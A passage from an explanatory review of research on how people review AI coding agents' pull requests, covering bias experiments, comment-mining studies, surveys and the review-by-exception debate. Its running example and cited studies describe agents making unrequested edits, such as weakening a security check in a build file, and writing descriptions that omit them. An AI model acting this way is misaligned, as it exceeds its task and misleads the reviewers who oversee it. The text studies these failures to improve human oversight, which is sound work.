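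Text also affects people deciding whether to use AI-written code themselves. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that including AI-written comments affected how much of an AI's JavaScript solution programmers adopted, whatever their expertise.

### Anchoring and confirmation bias

There are two competing explanations for why an author's text might mislead a reviewer. One is anchoring, or starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People guessed higher when the wheel had stopped on a higher number, though that number had nothing to do with the question.

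Anchoring also affects judgements about code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) told some of their 256 participants that an expert system had rated a piece of code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, and told others that the rating was 8. Both professionals and students rated the code as harder when told 8. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), a made-up score displayed next to the code had a similar effect. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, found that a workshop on such biases reduced anchoring in developers' estimates of their own productivity but did not remove it.

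The other explanation is confirmation bias, which *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) defines as a tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that confirm existing beliefs. A reviewer who has read "Fixes day-first dates" would open the parser, its callers and the tests to see whether that is true. These files can support the description, but the reviewer cannot tell from them that it is incomplete. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, designed prototype review tools to counter this bias. Developers received the tools well in usability tests, but this does not show that the tools help them find more faults.

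Either bias could lead a reviewer to approve the build edit. An anchored reviewer may read every file and still rate the change as safer than it is, because the description made it sound routine. With confirmation bias, the reviewer reads the wrong files or takes the build edit to be part of the date fix. None of these experiments on anchoring asked people to find bugs. Wyrich and colleagues told participants that the code had none, so their result doesn't show that anchoring makes people miss bugs.

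An experiment could separate anchoring from confirmation bias by giving some reviewers only a risk score and others only a claim about scope. The score could be openly random, as with the wheel of fortune. If reviewers' own risk ratings moved towards the random score but they still opened the same files for the same time, that would be anchoring. If the random score had no effect, but reviewers given the claim "This only affects dates" looked more at the date files and less at the build configuration, confirmation bias would be the better explanation.

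The second result may also reflect sensible reviewing rather than confirmation bias. If descriptions are usually accurate, it makes sense to start with the files they mention. Researchers could test this by telling reviewers that the agent had left something out of half its recent descriptions. Reviewers who were using the description sensibly would then check the files it didn't mention, while those with confirmation bias wouldn't change how they reviewed.

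### A missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that keeps an agent's diff fixed and varies only the agent's description of it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier studies of trust in AI-generated code and its review, and none has this design. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves for future work the question of which accompanying evidence improves the review of AI-written changes. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) and *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) both link descriptions to reviewers' responses in real projects, but this may be because better or simpler changes tend to come with clearer descriptions.

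The question matters because agents' descriptions can understate the scope of a change, as *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found. In the eye-tracking study, some reviewers checked code against its prompt, which suggests that people will use accompanying text if they have it.

The invoicing change could serve as the material. Every reviewer would get the same issue and the same 30 files, with one of five descriptions:

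| Description | What a comparison with the original would show |
|---|---|
| The agent's original: dates, callers, tests and formatting | – |
| A title only | Whether an incomplete description is worse than none |
| The original, plus the library upgrades | Whether admitting one extra edit prompts people to look for others |
| The original, plus the library upgrades and the build edit | Whether people object to an edit once they know about it |
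| The original, plus "No other changes" | Whether a false assurance stops people from looking |

The earlier experiments suggest opposite results for the third description. More reviewers will find the build edit if the description works like the comment about `null`, but fewer will if reviewers assume that an agent that admits to one extra edit has admitted to all of them.

The main outcome should be the share of reviewers who ask the agent to remove or justify the build edit before deciding whether to approve the change. Approval alone is too crude a measure, since a reviewer might reject the change because of the nine unrelated test files. Measuring whether reviewers notice the edit isn't enough either, because everyone who reads the fourth description will know about it, but some may take its mention as a sign that someone had agreed to it.

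The researchers should also record who opened `tools/build.yaml` and for how long, and ask everyone at the end which edits the issue didn't require. Objections to the edits in the four calling files would count as false alarms, because the fix needs those edits. Without a count of false alarms, a description that made people suspicious of everything would look like a success.

Each person could take part only once, to keep the edit unexpected. The researchers would need about 93 people per description, or 465 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who object. They would need more if they corrected for making several comparisons. Butler and colleagues recruited almost that many from a single company. Persuading people to review 2,386 lines would be harder than recruiting them. The researchers should let people stop whenever they normally would and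 keep the quick reviews in the analysis, because a description may cause harm by leading reviewers to stop early.

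## Records of which files receive review comments

The experiments on order and accompanying text used small changes and at most a few hundred people. Project records cover hundreds of thousands of pull requests, some with 30 files or more, and the reviewers were doing their ordinary jobs. But GitHub doesn't publish which files a reviewer opened, so most research on large changes uses review comments to infer where reviewers looked.

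### How researchers mine comments

When a reviewer comments on a line of a diff, GitHub stores the text, the file, the line, the account and the time. Researchers download these records, usually remove comments by bots and by the change's author, and count the remaining comments on each file.

The comment times also show the order in which a reviewer commented on files. Bouraffa and colleagues used only the first round of review and only one reviewer's comments, because later comments may follow from earlier ones. They then looked for "step backs", where a reviewer's next comment is on a file higher up the alphabetical list, and classed a review as non-alphabetical if it had even one. Suppose a reviewer of the invoicing change comments on the date parser, then on a test, then on a file in `src/invoices`. The third comment is a step back because `src/invoices` comes before `tests`.

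This is the order in which people write comments, which may differ from the order in which they read. A reviewer could read all 30 files before commenting. Bouraffa and colleagues think this is rare in demanding reviews because it takes extra work, but comments alone can't confirm that.

A purpose-built review page can also record which files reviewers view. For *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) logged which files were on screen while 29 developers at a company reviewed changes of five files each. The developers mostly opened files in the order shown, though some started from the end and some went to a C++ header file first. When the files were in alphabetical order, the developers left an average of 2.3 comments per change, so at least half the files typically had none. The log shows when each of those files was on screen, which comment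 records would not.

### What silence can mean

A reviewer may leave no comment on a file because it is fine, because its problems seem too small to mention, or because they never opened it. They may also have raised a problem in a chat or in person.

According to The Shape of Code, 69% of the pull requests in the data that Fregnan and colleagues used had no review comments. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company where AI wrote about 90% of them by the end of the study. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without one stayed at about half. The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, even as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

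The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise at that company. Perhaps the silent reviewers were reading carefully enough, or AI reviewers were catching the worst problems. But counting undone changes also misses many defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge. For example, nobody would undo the build edit in the invoicing change until they noticed it.

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetiştiren and Tüzün (2024) tested more directly whether a lack of comments means that reviewers neglected the code. (LGTM, "looks good to me", is a common way to approve a change.) In five large projects, 64.7% of pull requests had reviews without comments. When the researchers examined reviews by hand, they judged those without comments superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments. A lack of comments is therefore some evidence of a superficial review, although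 the researchers had little to judge when a review contained no text. Developers did not reopen the related issues significantly more often after reviews without comments.

A fall in comments over time is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing agents' code left 1.01 comments per review early on and 0.79 later, while approving more changes. Those whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the paper describes as consistent with declining effort. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, or if reviewers had learned to give the agents better instructions.

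Reviewers can leave many comments on a pull request without mentioning one of its files. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Of these pull requests, 69% also changed other files. Humans were the only reviewers on 882 of the 2,870, and 471 of those (53%) received no comments about the instruction file.

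These files resemble the build configuration in the invoicing example. They are often a small part of a larger change, they can affect the whole project, and ordinary tests don't check whether an edit to them is wise. The comparison suggests that reviewers often don't comment on such files, but it doesn't suggest that they would miss an edit as serious as the weakened security check.

### Fewer comments per file in large changes

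In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues measured how the chance of a comment depends on the size of a pull request. They collected 939,011 merged pull requests from 182 projects. Only 43% had a reviewer, and of those they kept the 330,343 that changed more than one file.

The study used a hurdle model, a statistical method for counts that are often zero. The first part of the model estimates whether a file gets any comments, and the second estimates how many it gets if it gets at least one. Size can have a different effect in each part.

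The first part has this form:

log(odds of a comment) = constant + 0.156 × later bug fix − 0.0915 × number of files

"Later bug fix" is 1 if the file's next change was a bug fix and 0 otherwise. Each additional file in the pull request lowers the odds that a given file gets a comment by 8.7% (e^−0.0915 ≈ 0.913).

Going from 5 files to 30 adds 25 files, so the odds shrink to 0.913^25, or about a tenth. To convert this into a probability, we need a starting point, which the paper doesn't provide. Suppose each file in a five-file change has a 30% chance of a comment:

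| Files in the change | Odds for a given file | Chance of a comment | Expected number of files with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 21% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 4% | 1.3 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, barely changes with size. If the starting chance were 50%, the expected number would be 2.5 files out of 5 and 2.8 out of 30. Reviewers seem to comment on roughly the same number of files however many the change contains, much as the typical reviewer at the company above kept commenting in about three reviews a month.

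Files that do get comments also get fewer of them in larger changes. In the second part of the model, the number of comments on these files falls by an estimated 1.7% with each additional file in the change, so it is about 35% lower in a change of 30 files than in one of 5.

The calculation assumes that each extra file has the same proportional effect, whether it is the sixth or the thirtieth, but the decline could level off. Little detail has been published on pull requests with about 30 files, because Rahman and colleagues put all those with more than 20 into one group when they analysed bugs by size.

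It also compares different pull requests rather than following one as it grows. Large changes often include renamed, reformatted or generated files that need no comment. In the invoicing change, the 12 reformatted files and the lockfile could lower the average file's chance of receiving a comment even if the reviewer studied the date parser closely.

The 4% is an average rather than a forecast for `tools/build.yaml`, because the model doesn't include a file's type or its position in the list. It also doesn't separate agents' changes from people's. The limit on how many files reviewers comment on probably applies to both, since it seems to come from their time and patience, but the starting chance of a comment may differ.

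### Comments at IntelliJ

*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* covers 51,566 code reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains's programming environment. The researchers removed reviews with only one changed file or no comments on the changed files. In the remaining 9,475 reviews, an average of 1.71 out of 14.82 changed files received a comment. That is close to the two files calculated above for changes of 10 to 20 files, although the IntelliJ figure leaves out reviews with no comments.

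Files further down the list received a smaller share of the comments, though the correlation was weak (−0.121). The researchers also compared the real alphabetical lists with randomly shuffled ones. They scored each review 1 if the first file in the list had a comment, 1/2 if the first file with a comment was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average score was 0.537 for the real lists and 0.491 for the shuffled ones.

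Reviewers' comments were therefore slightly concentrated on files near the top of the list. The experiment on file position suggests that order causes some of this, but the IntelliJ study can't show whether it does.

The most useful cases for studying neglect are 235 reviews in which a file was in the change from the start but reviewers commented on it only in a later round. Their average score was 0.364, so these late comments tended to be on files further down the list. Some of the difference must come from the number of files, which averaged 21 in these reviews. Sorting the files by the size of their edits raised the score only to 0.370, not a significant improvement.

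A late comment suggests that the reviewer passed over something the first time, though they may have saved a small point until the main problems were fixed. Only 2.5% of the reviews analysed included a late comment. A second round may give reviewers another chance to notice the build edit, but these records suggest that they rarely use it to comment on a file they had passed over.

### Comments and later bug fixes

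Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure whether review had worked. For each file, they found the next pull request that changed it. If a commit in that pull request changed the file and its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix", "error", "crash" or "fail", they counted the file as having a latent bug, meaning one the earlier review had missed.

By this measure, the rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% at position 30. The correlation with position was only 0.022, so position accounted for about 0.05% of the variation. Position is also confounded with pull request size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file.

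The rate of later fixes was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context and very large ones may overload them. A drop this large could also come from a few projects that made many similar ten-file changes. The comparison did not adjust for project or type of change, so it is not a good reason to aim for ten files, and they also warn against treating ten as an ideal.

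The measure is questionable because it counts so many files. Of the 756,814 files in the analysis, 57.5% supposedly had a latent bug. This is implausibly high as a rate of bugs missed in review, even though the analysis covers only files that someone changed again. A commit called "Fix typo" would count, and so might one that improves an error message.

In a manual check of 384 commits, two evaluators agreed with 97% and 99% of the labels. This supports the labelling of commit messages, but it doesn't show that the bug was present during the earlier review or that a reviewer could have spotted it. According to the paper, the later commit may repair an older bug or respond to a new requirement.

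A fairer test would compare the 57.5% with the share of all file edits that come in commits containing these words. If that share is also near 57%, the label mostly reflects how often developers write "fix". The measure would also miss most out-of-scope changes, because reformatting rarely needs a bug fix and the weakened security check could go unrepaired for years.

Files that received review comments were no less likely to contain a supposed latent bug. Files with such a bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after accounting for the size of the pull request. Among files that received comments, those with a supposed latent bug also had about 6% more comments. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap".

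However, reviewers probably comment more on difficult code, which is also more likely to need repairs later. Comments could therefore prevent many bugs and still be more common on buggy files. To find out whether comments help, researchers would need to compare equally risky files with and without them, but this analysis did not account for how complex a file was or how often it changed.

### Reviews that leave alphabetical order

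Bouraffa and colleagues found that 44.6% of reviews were out of alphabetical order, the order in which the tool lists files. Random commenting would produce a higher figure, because every review in the sample had comments on at least two files, and a random order is non-alphabetical half the time with two files and five times out of six with three. The 44.6% is therefore not evidence that reviewers pay little attention to the tool's order.

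In larger reviews, people who left the alphabetical order also tended to do so later. Among non-alphabetical reviews with comments on three files, 77% began with a file other than the alphabetically first of the three, compared with 49% for the equivalent measure in reviews with comments on ten files. If reviewers had commented on each file once in random order, the figures would be 80% and 90%. This supports the researchers' suggestion that people fall back on the tool's order when a review is large.

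Some of the non-alphabetical reviews matched other patterns. In 20.6%, comments went from the largest edit to the smallest. In 17.6%, they started with the files most similar to the pull request's title and description. Among reviews with comments on both tests and other code, 29% commented on all the tests first. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because a review with comments on two files has about an even chance of matching any such order. All three patterns became rarer as the number of files grew.

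The similarity pattern matters most for out-of-scope changes, because a reviewer who works from the description of the invoicing change would reach the build configuration late, if at all. But few reviewers seem to follow this order strictly in a large change, since no review with comments on seven or more files did.

Reviewers commented on an average of 42.1% of files in non-alphabetical reviews, compared with 39.0% in alphabetical reviews. Both figures are high because the sample excludes reviews with fewer than two commented files. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that tools should make it easier to review files in a non-alphabetical order.

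The difference in coverage only weakly supports that advice, because it could result from how the researchers classified reviews. Each additional file with a comment gives the reviewer another chance to comment out of alphabetical order. If the order were random, a review with comments on two files would be non-alphabetical 50% of the time, and one with comments on five files 99% of the time. Thorough reviews would therefore tend to fall in the non-alphabetical group even if order had no effect on thoroughness. The researchers also compared pull requests of the same size, but that doesn't remove this problem. A better comparison would classify each review by whether its first comment was on the first file in the full list, since later comments can't change that.

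## How agent-written pull requests are reviewed in practice

To find out how often agents' work is reviewed at all, researchers mostly use AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that identifies the ones coding agents wrote. Studies based on it cover public projects, usually popular ones, and much of the data dates from 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now.

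### Who reviews them

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories. These shares follow from their counts:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
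| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Some review was recorded on 71% of the agents' pull requests. Of those, 58% were reviewed only by AI and 8% only by people. People commented on 30.1% of all the agents' pull requests, almost the same as the 30.8% for pull requests written by people. When a person commented on an agent's pull request, an AI reviewer had usually commented too. If the AI commented first, its comments may have influenced where the person looked.

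People may have read some of the changes in the first row, because Duma and colleagues couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. A human comment isn't always an independent check, because the developer who gave an agent a task can comment as a reviewer when the agent opens the pull request from its own account.

The 71% also describes a relatively well-reviewed minority of agent pull requests. Across all 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, 61% had no recorded review. Excluding the comparison group leaves 23,980 pull requests in other repositories, and 74% of those had no recorded review. In such a repository, most likely nobody would write anything about any of the 30 files in the invoicing change, including the build edit.

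### What people write

Of the comments people left on agents' pull requests, 26% were commands to an agent and 9% were about automated build and test tools. On other people's pull requests, 1.6% of their comments were commands to an agent. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments using text patterns, such as an agent's name near a verb like "fix" or "rebase". In a manual check of 800 comments, 96.5% had been sorted correctly.

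The patterns identify whom a comment addresses, but not whether its writer evaluated the code. A reviewer who writes "@copilot fix the release check you weakened" has read the build edit closely, but the comment would probably count as a command. "LGTM" and "thanks," however, count as human review. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from substantive feedback but gave up because the boundary was unstable.

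Other studies looked at what the comments were about. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Haider and Zimmermann found twelve themes in 19,450 inline comments (those attached to a line of the diff) on 3,177 agent pull requests. The most common theme was whether the code works correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. A language model assigned the themes, and one person checked its labels. Haider and Zimmermann did not compare these comments with those on people's pull requests, so the ranking can't show whether agents' code attracts more complaints about correctness than other code does.

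Reviewers also point to code that the agent didn't touch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined how often this happens in 92,042 comments by people on agents' pull requests. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in the comments and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. In 6.5% of comments, at least one name matched an existing item outside the change. One comment consisted only of an instruction to use a particular helper function, which already existed in another file.

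The true share is probably higher. In a validation sample, about 82% of the program's matches on agents' pull requests were correct, but it found only 59% of the real references. Correcting for both errors gives an estimate of about 9%, though the estimate of missed references is based on very few cases. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests.

Such comments can catch omissions that a diff doesn't show, like the import screen that the agent overlooked in the invoicing program. If a reviewer knew about that screen and named its file in a comment, the comment would count toward the 6.5%. An objection to the build edit wouldn't count, because that file is part of the change. The figure is therefore evidence that reviewers bring outside knowledge to a change, but not that they catch out-of-scope edits.

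Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Haider and Zimmermann collected 19,450 comments, an average of about six per pull request. These findings could both be true if a minority of pull requests gets most of the comments.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al.) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That average covers only reviews where a conversation took place, so an agent's change can be likely to get no inline comments and still take longer to settle once someone starts discussing it.

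### Why the studies disagree

Some researchers find that agents' pull requests get more discussion than people's, and others find that they get less. Much of this depends on whose comments they count. The published totals from Duma and colleagues support either answer:

| Average comments per pull request | Agents' | People's |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
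| Comments by people, excluding those to agents and about build tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agents' pull requests get more comments than human-written ones in the first row because AI reviewers comment on them so much, but about 40% fewer in the last row. Some of that gap comes from classifying requests to an agent as commands, since a reviewer would phrase the same request to a human author in ordinary words. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

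The mix of agents in a dataset also affects its averages. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.3% of 33,707 agent pull requests were merged within a minute. The share was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex, 1.0% for Cognition's Devin and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests in the dataset and, by these figures, about 98% of those merged within a minute, so a pooled average mostly reflects how people use Codex.

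Farrag notes that Codex pull requests appear under the developer's own account, so a developer who merges one instantly may have inspected the diff before opening it. GitHub has no record of that inspection. Instant merges were smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines against 104 for the rest, and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%). Still, that 7.1% is roughly 680 pull requests that changed critical configuration and were merged within a minute, too quickly for anyone else to have reviewed them properly.

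Acceptance rates vary just as much. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed pull requests from popular Python projects. The projects merged 5,451 of 6,057 pull requests by Codex (90%) but 512 of 1,355 by Devin (38%). The rate across all five agents is 77%, or about 55% without Codex. These figures don't rank the agents by quality, because people may have given them different tasks and may have discarded bad Codex changes before submitting them.

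The choice of repositories can also change the result. Duma and colleagues found that people commented on 15.9% of all the agent pull requests they collected, about half the share for people's pull requests. The gap almost disappears in repositories that have both kinds. Khelifi and colleagues also used repositories with both kinds, but Farrag reports that they found people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. Khelifi's team looked at closed agent pull requests and may have counted different actions as interventions. Both studies also pooled pull requests across repositories, so a few projects with many agent pull requests could account for some of the difference.

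Farrag found that reviewers mention outside code more often in larger repositories. In the main analysis, this rise was 15% steeper for agents' pull requests, measured as a ratio of odds ratios. The difference disappeared after an adjustment for which agent wrote the change and in which month.

### What predicts acceptance and review effort

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both outcomes from what is visible when the author opens a pull request. The lengths of the description and the title were among the most useful features for predicting acceptance, ahead of most measures of the code. For review effort, which they measured by the number of comments and the time to merge, the size of the change and the number of files mattered more.

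The models predict neither acceptance nor effort well. The best model of acceptance was right 92.0% of the time, but 91.8% of the pull requests were merged, so always guessing "merged" would do almost as well. On a fairer test, picking out the merged pull request from a pair in which the other was rejected, the model would be right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models of effort explained 20% of the variation in comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge.

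Pull requests with longer descriptions are accepted more often, but careful contributors may simply write more, so this doesn't show that the descriptions persuade reviewers. It does suggest that how well a pull request is presented is partly separate from how much work it takes to review, since a well-described change can still take an afternoon to check.

Dao and colleagues predicted effort much more accurately. They tried to identify the fifth of agent pull requests with the most reviews and comments. Given one pull request from that fifth and one from the rest, their model would pick out the high-effort one about 96% of the time. If maintainers flagged the fifth that the model ranked highest, they would catch 69% of the high-effort pull requests.

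The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 83% when the researchers tested it on repositories it had not seen. The accuracy of a model that used only the number of changed lines fell further, from 93% to 65%. Size seems to be a good predictor only within familiar projects, perhaps because reviewers discuss changes more in some projects than in others.

The wording of the description was almost useless for predicting effort. A language model given only the text scored 52%, barely better than chance. But the description's length was one of the three most influential features in the full model.

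The effort score included messages from bots, but Dao and colleagues report that leaving these messages out changed the classification of only 1% of pull requests. This is surprising, given that AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests in the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared. Perhaps people and bots tend to comment on the same large changes.

Predicted effort is an imprecise way to find out-of-scope changes. The researchers suggest flagging agent pull requests with more than 500 added lines. The invoicing change might well meet that threshold, but only because of the reformatting and the lockfile. If the agent had made only the date fix, its tests and the build edit, the pull request would have had 76 changed lines and counted as small. The edit that most needs a reviewer's attention accounts for two of those lines.

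### What reviewers say they prioritise

Surveys can capture decisions that leave no trace on GitHub, such as putting off a pull request or reading only half of it. But they record what people believe they do, and participants in the eye-tracking studies were sometimes wrong about where they had looked.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Newman, Bird and two colleagues, reports the largest recent survey of reviewers working with AI. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then received 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. Not everyone saw every question, so many of the percentages below come from a few hundred people.

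Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. 56% said they spent more effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI reviewers dealt with the small errors. Others said they had to make it because of the amount of code.

Reviewers who focus on intent should be more likely to question the build edit, since nothing in the customer's complaint explains it. One developer said in an interview that language models tend to add things nobody needs yet, and that the author, when asked whether an addition was intended, often admits it wasn't. But reviewers can also check intent for the pull request as a whole, and the invoicing change passes that check because it fixes British dates.

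*Who Pays the Review Cost?* examines how reviewers decide whether to start a review. The 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and most had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Before looking at one in detail, 66.5% wanted its automated tests to pass and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of the author. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%), while 51.0% cited a very large change that the author had not split up.

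The description of the invoicing change would probably satisfy these reviewers because it is specific and the tests pass. Entry criteria like these protect reviewers from badly prepared work, but don't help them detect an omission in a well-written description.

The respondents also rated how likely they were to accept different kinds of change without asking for more explanation, assuming the tests passed. These are the shares who chose "likely" or "very likely":

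| Type of change | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, and it asked about extra explanation from a human, which may have prompted people to want some. The order of the rows is still informative. Reviewers say they would approve additional tests fairly readily, and the invoicing change includes nine files of tests that nobody requested. Almost nobody would accept a security change without an explanation, but that caution helps only if the reviewer realises that a line in a build file is a security change.

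Only 10.2% of the developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues for *Breaking the Alphabet* considered alphabetical file order the best, and 57.6% said it made them switch context more, disrupted their reasoning or contributed to fatigue. About two thirds wanted to choose the order themselves. The questions weren't about agent-written changes, and a preference for another order doesn't show that reviewers would find more problems with it.

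### What they say they leave out

Many reviewers say they don't read everything. When Newman and colleagues asked which ways of limiting their attention they used more than before, 57% said they were more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, 38% said they held back comments on minor issues, and 36% said they judged the risk of a change to decide how closely to read it.

Some of this is deliberate, but 35% of surveyed reviewers said that at least half the time, their review was less thorough than they wanted. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% less often. Oversized changes and time pressure are likely causes. In the same survey, 60% met oversized changes more often than before (13% less often), and 42% felt more pressure to review quickly (13% felt less).

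In the interviews, one developer said they had lost the patience to read line by line, and another said that many people approved pull requests as a formality. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, one respondent no longer reviewed broad AI-written refactoring in a single pass and asked for it in smaller stages. Other respondents had stopped writing long explanations for contributors who seemed to be forwarding an agent's output.

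A few people had instead started reviewing routine changes more closely. One respondent used to skim routine code and added tests, but now examined them as closely as possible because AI-written tests can look thorough while checking nothing. Practices like this are the best defence against edits hidden in routine files, but the surveys didn't measure how many reviewers open a build configuration or a lockfile, so they can't show how common the defence is.

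AI tools may also change what reviewers leave to others. Among respondents who answered questions about AI-assisted review, 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes in a pull request to prioritise. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The survey didn't test whether those reviews missed more problems.

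The interviews and the survey sometimes conflict, which is a reason not to rely too much on vivid quotations. Interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions left out the reasons for a change. In the survey, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and only 20% said more often. Newman and colleagues chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads, while the survey went to a random sample of people who commented on code. The busiest reviewers may see the worst pull requests. Descriptions may also have become fuller on average while still leaving out what an expert most wants to know.

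Most people surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* say they apply extra conditions to AI-written changes. Yet in public repositories, people comment on agents' pull requests about as often as on those written by people, and write fewer ordinary comments when they do. Both findings can be true, because a reviewer who rejects a vague pull request outright leaves no line comments, and one who runs the code locally before approving it may leave none either. Nobody has matched survey answers to the same people's review histories, so it remains unknown how much of the scrutiny they report is applied to the code.

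### Whether people should read every line

Reviewers may already ration their attention, but there is still disagreement about whether organisations should accept this or try to reverse it. Newman and colleagues describe policies at both extremes. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

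Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for a middle position called "review by exception" in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). Teams expect review to do many jobs, and Laycock thinks they could do most of them better earlier in development. A team can compare designs before anyone implements one. Junior engineers learn more from working beside an experienced colleague than from comments on finished code. Automated checks can enforce formatting, known security rules and the main architectural constraints.

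People would then review only the changes that need human judgement. Laycock's examples include fundamental changes to the architecture, changes that cross a sensitive security boundary or could cause widespread damage, and changes the team isn't confident about. On this view, requiring a senior engineer to inspect every line when agents produce ten times as much code would only create a backlog.

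Laycock was responding to Brian Houck's defence of code review, *What are code reviews even for?* In Laycock's summary, Houck worries that automating review away would remove a way for teams to share knowledge, train junior engineers and feel responsible for each other's code. The software would keep growing while the people in charge of it understood less and less. Laycock shares that fear but considers compulsory pull requests a weak protection against it.

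The survey by Newman and colleagues partly supports each side. Respondents agreed, by 62% to 19%, that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before and, by 50% to 28%, that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. So the teaching that Houck wants to preserve may already be disappearing from review. But there was no significant change in how useful they found review for keeping up with the codebase. One interviewee said they were reluctant to automate review because it was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

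Early design work can settle what the agent should build, but it can't cover an edit nobody planned. A team could spend an hour discussing dates and never mention the release settings. A person or tool still has to compare the finished change with the request to catch out-of-scope edits.

How well review by exception does this depends on what triggers the exception. If the developer decides from the description, the invoicing change looks like a routine date fix and nobody looks further. If an automatic rule requires human review whenever a change touches `tools/build.yaml`, the reviewer gets two lines to check and knows why they matter. That is probably better protection than asking the same person to read 2,386 lines, but it only works if somebody listed the file in advance. General reading can catch harm that no rule anticipated, and this seems a stronger argument for it than mentoring,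 which teams can do elsewhere.

However, universal review protects a project only if people actually read the changes. The realistic alternative to review by exception is the partial review seen in the records and surveys. Even in the better-reviewed repositories, about 70% of agents' pull requests get no written comment from a person. Defenders of universal review need to explain how they would change that. Requiring an approval wouldn't fix it, because people can approve without reading.

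Evidence about outcomes could narrow the dispute. A company could plant harmless but unrequested edits in agents' changes and randomly assign each change to full review or review by exception, with the same total reviewing time for both. It would put some of the edits in files that the exception rules cover and some in files that they don't. If full review caught more of the edits in the uncovered files, the company would know what its rules were missing and how many hours of review it took to find those edits.

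## What agents change beyond the task and what they report

How useful it is to read every line depends partly on how often agents make edits nobody asked for and how often their descriptions omit them. Researchers have measured extra edits mostly on benchmark tasks, where tests help show which code a fix needs. They have measured the accuracy of agents' descriptions using public pull requests.

### Undoing a patch block by block

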